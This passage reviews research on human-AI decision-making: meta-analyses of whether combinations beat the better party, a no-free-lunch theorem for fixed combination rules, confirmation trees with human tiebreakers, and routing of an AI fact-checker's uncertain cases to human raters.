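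Most of these experiments used systems older than today's large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of human and AI again did better than the human alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

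The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one comparison in ten included the AI working alone. The other comparisons can test whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI's own performance. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, which they call a sanity check, and a second AI agent checked more. Some of the extracted numbers may therefore be wrong.

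### Advice compared with pooling

Vaccaro and colleagues report that in more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their average therefore measures how well people take advice, not how well a fixed rule performs when it combines separate answers from a person and an AI.

A person advised by an AI has to judge the case and decide how far to trust the AI, and may trust it too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with radiologists that show both errors. In one, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. The suggestions led the doctors to make the same mistakes as the AI, which removes the independence that pooling relies on. In the other, AI predictions did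 not raise average accuracy because radiologists gave them too little weight.

Margondai and colleagues also report an experiment in which physicians solved diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians would have scored far higher if they had adopted the model's answers.

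In the 2024 review, the average loss against the better party was smaller in comparisons where people saw the AI's confidence (−0.12) than in those where they did not (−0.29), but the difference was not significant. Sharing confidence let pairs of observers beat their better member, but an AI's confidence helps only if the person can compare it with their own, and an AI's "85%" may not mean what a person means by it.

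Few experiments tried anything other than advice. Three gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task, and their four effect sizes had an average g of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI learned to classify images and to predict how well a human would classify each one. It classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the others to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

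In another experiment, the AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch and 4.7 for the AI's drafts. Splitting work between people and an AI does not help if the AI gets a part that people do better.

### Feedback and explanations

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 review underestimates what people and AI can do together, because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Two of the team, Ralf Kurvers and Stefan Herzog, also worked on the studies of doctors.

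They went through all 74 papers again and recorded how each experiment was set up. Participants typically did a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and without learning the correct answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. These supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

| Effect sizes included | With feedback | Without feedback |
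|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The figures are values of g against the better party, with 95% credible intervals. The evidence that feedback matters was weak overall, but stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome. Without feedback, it is hard to tell a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer from one of a right answer.

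The reanalysis makes it less certain that people cannot add to a stronger AI, but it does not show that feedback produces complementarity. Even in the most favorable condition, the interval includes zero, and that estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes. (The two groups with explanations add up to 172 effect sizes, but Vaccaro and colleagues list only 142 with explanations, so one of the counts may be wrong.)

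None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so studies with feedback may also differ from the others in other ways. The pattern stayed in the same direction when the researchers accounted for each other study characteristic in turn. They say that firm conclusions require experiments that vary feedback directly. An earlier version of their paper said that explanations increase synergy "only" when people get feedback, but the published version says "mainly".

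Thirty trials also give participants little to learn from. Short tests often rank two similar raters wrongly, so participants could easily misjudge whether they or the AI were better. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved toward a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals. People who label new cases often have no such signals, because nobody knows the correct answers yet.

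### Why no fixed rule is always safe

If people take advice badly, a mechanical rule might do better, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a limit on what any such rule can guarantee.

Suppose two or more judges each state a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each judge is calibrated, which means that when the judge says 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident judge.

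Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible situation with calibrated judges. They prove that every reliable strategy always follows the same judge, with two exceptions. It may depart from that judge when at least one judge says 0% or 100%, or when the judge it follows says exactly 50%, though the second exception is immaterial.

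An example with 100 cases shows why. A human and an AI each give yes a 90% probability in 50 of the cases and a 40% probability in the other 50. Both judges are calibrated, so the answer is yes in 45 of the cases where a judge says 90% and in 20 of the cases where the judge says 40%. Each judge alone answers yes at 90% and no at 40%, and gets 45 + 30 = 75 cases right. The table shows three situations that fit this description. Its first three rows give the number of cases where the answer is yes, out of all cases of that kind.

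| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 90% | 45 of 45 | 40 of 45 | 31 of 32 |
| One says 90%, the other 40% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 28 of 36 |
| Both say 40% | 20 of 45 | 15 of 45 | 6 of 32 |
| Right answers, either judge alone | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Right answers, confidence rule | 70 | 80 | 85 |

In the first situation, the more confident judge is wrong in all ten disagreements, so the confidence rule gets only 70 right, fewer than either judge alone. Averaging also gets 70 right, because the average of 90% and 40% is 65%, which gives the same answer as the more confident judge. Following the less confident judge would get 80 right here but only 70 in the second situation. The judges state the same probabilities equally often in both situations, so no rule based only on those probabilities can distinguish the two. The only way to get at least 75 right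 in both situations is to side with the same judge in every disagreement.

A calibrated judge who says 90% is right in 90% of all such cases, but may be right far less often in those where the other judge disagrees. In the first situation, such a judge is never right when the other disagrees.

The third column shows why the theorem is consistent with the gains from independent errors. It assumes that, once the correct answer to a case is given, knowing one judge's probability doesn't help predict the other's. The more confident judge is then right in 28 of 36 disagreements, and the confidence rule gets 85 cases right. The theorem covers every possible situation, including ones like the first, which Condorcet's jury theorem and the log-odds weights exclude by assuming independence.

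Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra information that can make pooling work. The first is that the judges are independent, which they point out nobody can guarantee for a human and an algorithm. The second is a record of how the judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth. With such a record, someone who had checked a few dozen disagreements from the first situation would learn to side with the less confident judge.

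The exception for certainty also suggests a division of labor in which one judge decides every case and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The guarantee holds only if the second judge is never wrong when certain. A judge who says 95% does not qualify, for the same reason that the judges who said 90% failed in the first situation. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the safety of this arrangement depends on how often the second judge is right when claiming to be sure.

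The theorem proves that every such rule fails in some situation, but it does not prove that such situations are common. The radiologists reading mammograms gained from a majority vote, even though that rule must fail on some set of cases.

### Correcting each other's mistakes

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask what must happen in individual cases for a human-AI combination to beat both parties. They describe Peng and colleagues' theorem as showing that, in general, rules based only on the parties' overall accuracy cannot do this. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the rules in the theorem use a probability for each case and do beat both parties in some situations.

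Their main result assumes that the final decision keeps any answer on which the human and the AI agree, so that only disagreements matter. They define two conditions:

- **Human correction.** When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic correction.** When the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

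The combination beats both the human and the AI if and only if both conditions, human correction and algorithmic correction, hold. Because a combination that beats the more accurate party also beats the other, human correction is enough when the AI is more accurate alone, and algorithmic correction is enough when the human is.

The reasoning resembles the count of rescues and spoiled cases in a majority vote. Start from a policy of always following the AI. Each time the final decision sides with the human instead, it either removes an AI mistake or adds a human one. The final accuracy is therefore

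AI's accuracy + share of cases where the human rightly overrules the AI − share where the human wrongly does

People advised by an AI are more accurate than the AI alone exactly when their right overrulings outnumber their wrong ones. This condition nearly restates the goal, so it doesn't explain how to reach it, but a clinic can use it to decide which cases to count, namely those in which a clinician overruled the AI.

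Campagner and colleagues did this count for seven sets of medical decisions. In each, doctors diagnosed a case alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The percentages in the table come from their published counts. The last two columns show how often the doctor's first answer was right, first among all disagreements with the AI and then among those where the doctor kept that answer.

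| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Doctor right, all disagreements | Doctor right, own answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 52% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 58% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 55% | 59% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 43% | 49% |
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 44% | 46% |
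| Intestinal bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 32% | 39% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 32% | 41% |

The final decisions beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in the three tasks where the doctors were more accurate, and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. This matches the split in the 2024 review. Algorithmic correction held in all seven tasks, while human correction failed in those four.

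In every task, doctors were right more often when they kept their own answer than in disagreements with the AI overall, so they had some sense of when to overrule it. This sense was strongest for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. Those two studies used real AI systems, while the other five tasks used simulated ones, whose mistakes may give doctors fewer clues.

The spinal X-ray doctors also sometimes changed an answer they had shared with the AI, which corrected 10 decisions and spoiled 16, out of 288. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general condition, that the net gain from settling disagreements must exceed the net loss from such changes. The doctors rightly overruled the AI 45 times and wrongly 9 times, a net gain of 36. After subtracting the net loss of 6, they had 30 more right answers than the AI alone.

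The largest gain came where the doctors and the AI were almost equally accurate, with 227 and 224 right answers out of 288. But similar accuracy did not guarantee a gain. The doctors and the AI were about four points apart on both colorectal lesions and knee MRI. With the AI's advice, the doctors improved on colorectal lesions, where they had been more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI on knee MRI, where it had been more accurate.

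In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that doctors lost accuracy mostly by trusting it too little. The doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time. When the AI was right and the doctor wrong, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that people come to rely on a strong AI too much and stop catching its errors.

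The failures also have a simpler explanation. A more accurate AI is right in most disagreements, so doctors have to choose more carefully when to overrule it. With intestinal bleeding, the doctors were right in 32% of all disagreements and 39% of those where they kept their answer. To beat the AI, they needed to be right in more than 50% of the cases where they kept their answer.

The researchers acknowledge that the seven cases are not a controlled test. Three come from one study, and the counts include many doctors' readings of the same images. The researchers recommend having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, to keep them thinking for themselves. People already did this in all seven tasks, and the AI alone still did better in four. To show that a stronger AI reduces correction, an experiment would need to vary the AI's accuracy with the same doctors and images.

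## Two people and an AI voting independently

On average, people who receive an AI's advice are less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The two can instead judge separately, with a fixed rule to combine their answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose one such rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A first reader and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise a second person, the tiebreaker, judges the case and decides. At least one human therefore always backs the final answer, which may matter to patients, courts and regulators.

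### A majority vote that skips unneeded readings

The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote of the two people and the AI, provided that the tiebreaker judges a case as they would have without knowing it was disputed. When the first reader and the AI agree, they already have two of the three votes, so the tiebreaker could not change the result. When they disagree, the tiebreaker's vote makes the majority. This holds whether or not the judges' errors are independent.

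A second person needs to vote only when the first person and the AI disagree, which saves work. Suppose people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI then disagree on 32.5% of cases, so each case needs about 1.3 human readings on average. A majority vote of three people that stops as soon as two agree needs about 2.4.

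The tree replaces one of three human voters with the AI, so if errors are independent, it beats three people whenever the AI is more accurate than a person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested this on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human readings. It also beat majority votes of 15 people in all six datasets.

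Many AI systems give a probability that a lesion is malignant, and users choose the cut-off above which the AI flags it. This choice affects whether the tree misses more malignant lesions or raises more false alarms. If the cut-off is so low that the AI flags every lesion, the tree flags a lesion whenever either person does. If it is so high that the AI flags none, the tree flags a lesion only when both people do. Cut-offs in between give intermediate results. In each dataset, the tree with at least one cut-off caught more positive cases than the human majority did, with fewer false alarms.

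### Ten comparisons with AI advice

Members of the same team then compared the tree's results with the decisions of people who had been shown the AI's answer, which is the usual practice. They reanalyzed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 unaided judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, and used the tree's rule to combine these judgments with the AI's answers. Nobody served as a tiebreaker, so these were virtual groups like those in the studies of doctors.

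| Task | AI alone is right | Tree's gain over advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases that need a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
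| True and false headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colon lesions, expert doctors | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colon lesions, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The tree did better than advice in all ten datasets, although four of the intervals include zero. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases came from the rearrest dataset, where the gain was unusually large. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The tree also took more work, because an advised person works alone while the tree needs a tiebreaker on 20% to 49% of cases.

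### Why tiebreakers did better than advised people

The two methods differ mainly in how they settle disagreements between a person and the AI. The table shows how often each method was right in those cases.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker | 71% | 47% |

When advised people disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answer, switching to the AI's in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend and never saw the AI's answer. They sided with the AI more than twice as often as advised people did, both when it was right and when it was wrong (53% against 20%).

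Which method is more accurate therefore depends on x, the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the AI is right. The tree settles 0.71x + 0.47(1−x) of disagreements correctly, and advised people settle 0.34x + 0.80(1−x). The tree does better when x is above about 47%. The AI systems were more accurate than the people on average, so they were usually right in more than half of the disagreements. The calculation uses average rates, and the actual rates differ between tasks.

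The rates for advised people are also rough. In four of the datasets, different people judged with and without the AI, so the researchers inferred how often people switched by comparing the two groups. When everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, they counted the case as a rejection of its advice, which probably makes the switching rates too low. The accuracy gains in the previous table do not depend on these estimates.

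Other experiments have also found that people give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found this in an online fact-checking experiment and attribute it largely to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

An advised person can fail by being too reluctant to switch or by being unable to tell good advice from bad. On the hotel reviews, people would have matched or beaten the tree by taking more of the advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so taking more advice indiscriminately would not have helped. They would have needed to be much better at recognizing when the AI was right.

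In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) show how much the benefit of AI advice depends on people's reluctance to follow it. Participants had to separate real hotel reviews from ones that paid writers had invented. Their accuracy was 51% without help and about 62% when they saw the AI's answer. It rose to about 75% when they were also told that the AI was about 87% accurate. Two unaided people and the AI voting independently would have scored about 69%, so advice did better than the vote once participants knew the AI's accuracy.

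Stating an AI's accuracy might, however, lead people to rely on a bad AI. Lai and Tan also varied the accuracy figure they gave participants, and found that people trusted the AI more with a figure than without one, even when the figure was low.

Explanations helped less consistently. In four of the datasets, some participants also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. The tree beat advice in almost all of these conditions. The clear exceptions were two hotel review conditions, where people saw the AI's answer with either its accuracy or a heatmap of influential words.

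### When the tree beats the AI alone

A method that does better than advised people has achieved little if the AI alone would have done better than both. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, about 18 percentage points more often than the tree.

The tree sends every disagreement between the first reader and the AI to the tiebreaker, so it is more accurate than the AI exactly when the tiebreaker is right in more of those disagreements than the AI is.

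The tree is a majority vote, so the condition for three raters applies, with the AI as the most accurate rater. If errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the tree beats the AI only if the AI's log-odds of being correct are less than twice each person's.

| Each person is right | Tree beats any AI below | Tree's accuracy with an 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
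| 60% | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 96.3% |

Two people who are each right 75% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to 90% of the time. If they are right only 51.1% of the time, as on the hotel reviews, they can improve only on an AI that is barely better than a coin toss. The hotel-review AI was right in about 86% of its disagreements with the first reader, and the tree passed all of those disagreements to someone who was right about half the time. If errors were independent, this tree would be right 70% of the time, close to the 69% that the experimental results imply.

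The same condition gives how accurate people must be for the vote to beat the AI in each of the ten datasets. They must be right about 51% of the time for the headlines, 59% for rearrest, 65% to 70% for deepfakes, skin cancer, colon lesions and the sentiment of reviews, and 72% for the hotel reviews. The people who judged the book reviews were right 88% of the time, well above the accuracy required. If errors were independent, the three voting together would be right 95% of the time on those reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone.

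But real errors are not independent. Berger and colleagues found that the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six of their datasets, even where the AI was only slightly better than the people. They had chosen the AI's cut-off to suit the tree, so the comparison if anything favored the tree. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Confirmation trees* that the procedure outperformed both human experts and algorithms at diagnosing skin lesions, but the two skin cancer datasets in the 2026 paper do not support that.

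Overlapping mistakes explain much of the shortfall. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's. In a majority vote of three, mistakes shared by the two weaker judges reduce the gain. For two people who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, each 0.1 of error correlation between the people lowers the vote's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, so the gain over the AI disappears at about 0.24.

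People also seem to share mistakes with the AI. In the pooled data, tiebreakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right but only 47% when it was wrong. If errors were independent, tiebreakers would be equally accurate in both cases. At those rates, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is right in fewer than about 62% of disagreements. It therefore beats both the AI and advised people only when the AI is right in roughly 47% to 62% of disagreements.

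Mistakes that the first reader shares with the AI are also hard to notice, because the tree accepts their agreement without further checks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines how far agreement among several judges can be trusted. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. At an error correlation of 0.3, this falls to 89%. An organization that reviewed only the disputed cases would never find these shared errors, so it would also need to check a sample of the cases where the first reader and the AI agreed.

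### Stronger and weaker readers

The team also examined who gains most from the tree. In six of the ten datasets, the same people had judged with and without advice. The researchers sorted them into low, middle and high performers. For each group, they compared the tree's accuracy when that group served as the first reader with the group's own accuracy when given advice. The table shows the tree's gain in percentage points.

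| Task | Low performers | Middle performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal rearrest | 11.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Deepfake videos | 8.4 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Colon lesions, expert doctors | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Colon lesions, less experienced doctors | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | −0.1 | 1.2 | 8.4 |

The tree did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though only nine of the gains were clearly above zero. Low performers gained most on rearrest and deepfakes, probably because the tiebreaker was usually more skilled than they were. In the larger skin cancer dataset, by contrast, almost all of the gain went to high performers.

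The order of the two readers affects how many cases each one reads, but not the tree's accuracy, because a majority vote does not depend on who votes first. Suppose a trainee is right 70% of the time, a senior doctor 85% and an AI 80%, with independent errors. The tree is right 88% of the time in either order. If the trainee reads first, the senior doctor reads only the 38% of cases on which the trainee and the AI disagree. If the senior doctor reads first, she reads every case and the trainee reads 29%. For this reason, the researchers recommend using scarce experts as tiebreakers.

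Two skilled readers have the best chance of improving on a strong AI, because the accuracy an AI needs to match the tree rises steeply as the readers become more accurate. In *In search for complementarity*, Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024) tested the tree on deepfakes, rearrest and skin tumors and found that it could beat both the algorithm and human-only trees when the people performed well. They attribute this to skilled people disagreeing with the algorithm on the right cases.

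## Human fact-checkers added to a more accurate AI rater

The confirmation tree brings in a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Routing needs fewer people, because a fixed rule predicts whether a person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case and sends the case to that judge alone. AI developers could use routing when they collect ratings to train and test their models. On some tasks, an AI rater is already more accurate than the people developers hire, and people who take advice from a stronger AI do worse on average than the AI alone.

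Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing for fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people specially trained in fact-checking labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks by skilled people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and used the most common verdict among those that remained, about 33 per sentence on average.

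The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a single human rater on 75.1%, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%.

### Mistakes the human raters shared

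If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 90% of the time, which would have beaten the AI. Even a majority of three such raters would be right 84% of the time. The actual majority was right on only 80.6%, so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

For example, suppose that a fifth of the sentences mislead most people. Each rater judges about 20% of these and 89% of the others correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent. A single rater is then right 75% of the time and a majority vote of five raters is right 80% of the time, close to what the researchers measured. The correlation between two raters' errors is about 0.4. Hiring more raters would not help, because even a very large crowd would get every misleading sentence wrong and so be right only 80% of the time.

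The amount of overlap is uncertain. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which would mean that the raters shared fewer mistakes, though still many. A later round of the experiment also suggests that raters' mistakes overlapped. Single raters were then right 82.7% of the time, so a majority vote of three raters with independent errors would have been right 92% of the time, but majority votes among an average of 3.6 raters were right only 85.8% of the time. The researchers didn't study why the mistakes overlapped. Raters may have found the same unreliable web pages or misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

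As with the confirmation tree, shared mistakes make it risky to let people vote with the AI on every sentence. A vote among two of these raters and the AI would be right 89.2% of the time if all errors were independent, but less than 84% if the two people's errors had a correlation of 0.4.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

Routing can avoid this problem by leaving most sentences to the AI. Jain and colleagues defined the AI's confidence as the share of its usable outputs that gave the more common verdict. If the AI rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 usable outputs, its confidence is 61%. Confidence is always at least 50% because there are only two possible verdicts. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human raters' majority verdict.

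This sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI is right | Human majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI's confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI got about 169 right and the people about 200. Letting people decide these therefore adds about 30 right answers, and 30 out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points:

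87.7% + (280/1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 87.7% + 1.6% = 89.3%

The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). It came from adding human raters who, even with their votes combined, were seven points less accurate than the AI overall.

Routing sentences to people worked because their accuracy dropped less than the AI's on sentences the AI was uncertain about. Compared with the sentences the AI was confident about, accuracy was about 32 points lower for the AI and about 11 points lower for the people. If both had dropped equally, the people would have remained less accurate than the AI, and sending them any group of sentences would have reduced accuracy.

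### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people on the sentences it was unsure about, although it was less accurate there than they were. They divided a new set of participants into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results.** The AI's search queries and short extracts from the pages it found.
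- **Evidence.** The quotations that the AI had selected from those pages, along with the search results.
- **Reasoning.** The AI's list of claims in the sentence and its explanation of whether each was true.
- **Judgments.** The AI's verdicts.
- **Confidence.** The AI's confidence in its overall verdict.

One of the nine groups saw a debate, in which one complete output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

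On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. This is the accuracy of single raters, because the groups were too small for majority votes. Only the group shown the evidence and search results, without the reasoning or verdict, did significantly better, at 73.3% (p = 0.023). Raters shown only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, and those shown the debate were right 64.9% of the time.

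The researchers found out why by separating the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had misjudged. The 45% in the table is implied by the group's overall accuracy.

| What raters saw | Raters right when AI was right | Raters right when AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | 45% | 69.8% |

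Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments followed them, gaining about 15 points of accuracy when the AI was right and losing about 16 when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence gained about half as much when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. That evidence was quoted word for word from web pages, so it could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. These raters also had to reach their own conclusions, which kept them from copying the AI's mistakes.

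The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, the AI must be right more than about 74% of the time for showing its reasoning and judgments to help more than showing evidence alone. It was right on 92% of the sentences it was confident about, so the full output might well help people more on those. But the AI alone would probably still do better than the people it was helping, so those sentences should not go to people.

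The debate neither helped nor misled raters. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and that raters had to read about twice as much text as in any other group, so many of them may have ignored it. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference overall and did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

The result for evidence calls for some caution because it is the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group. A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006 for significance. However, the pattern in the table has a plausible explanation, and the harm from showing the AI's reasoning and judgments when they were wrong was much clearer (p < 0.001).

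### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

To collect enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, a single rater was right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. The majority vote gave about 67 more right answers than the AI, which raised the accuracy of routing to 91.3%. This was significantly higher than the earlier 89.3% with unaided raters (p = 0.001).

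However, both the raters and the help they received had changed. The researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, which meant many raters had already practiced the task, while those behind the 89.3% figure were new to the experiment. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy.

Practice may have improved accuracy. In a third round, unaided single raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, close to the 75.1% that raters had reached with evidence. People who did well may also have been more likely to return, which would raise accuracy even if no one had improved.

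With these raters, routing still beat the AI alone, with 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no help. Showing them the evidence raised accuracy to 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 88.9%. On the uncertain sentences, single raters who saw everything were right 70.0% of the time, four percentage points less often than unaided raters (p = 0.004).

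The gain from routing was therefore more stable than the gain from assistance. If a developer tested assistance on new raters and then kept using it for months, it might no longer help. All the forms of assistance also made raters slower.

### The threshold and the reference labels

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on 1,918 sentences, and they reported its accuracy on those same sentences. They call this a key limitation. Choosing the best of many thresholds favors those that happened to suit these sentences, much as picking the top scorer on a short test favors lucky raters.

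The bias is probably small, because the researchers adjusted only one number and a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. The third round is a partial check, since the 62% threshold worked again with new human ratings. But that round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it does not show that the threshold would work on other material.

The reference labels are a bigger concern. As in the study of MR images, the people who supplied them may have made some of the same mistakes as the human raters, and the human majority would then get credit for errors. On the uncertain sentences, the majority had about 30 more right answers than the AI. Correcting a label that wrongly favored the majority would take one right answer from it and give one to the AI, so correcting 15 such labels, about 5% of the 280, would erase the lead.

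The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. Still, experts are probably most likely to be wrong on the sentences where the AI's outputs are almost evenly split. The bias could also favor the AI, because it learned from skilled human fact-checkers, who may have shared some habits with the labelers. Experts could settle the question with little effort by rechecking the sentences on which the AI and the human majority disagreed, without knowing who gave which answer.

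### Routing on other kinds of task

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing also works outside fact-checking. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed this project. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. Some required searching the web, reading a long text, solving a logic puzzle or knowing graduate-level science. For others, people read a conversation with an AI assistant and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

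The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions unaided, at least three per question. The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left little room for people to improve on it. They chose their thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured accuracy on the other 952, which avoided the DeepMind study's threshold problem.

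The AI was right on 68.9% of these 952 questions, the majority of three people on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%. The routing rule's gain over the AI was about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the gain is not evidence that routing helped.

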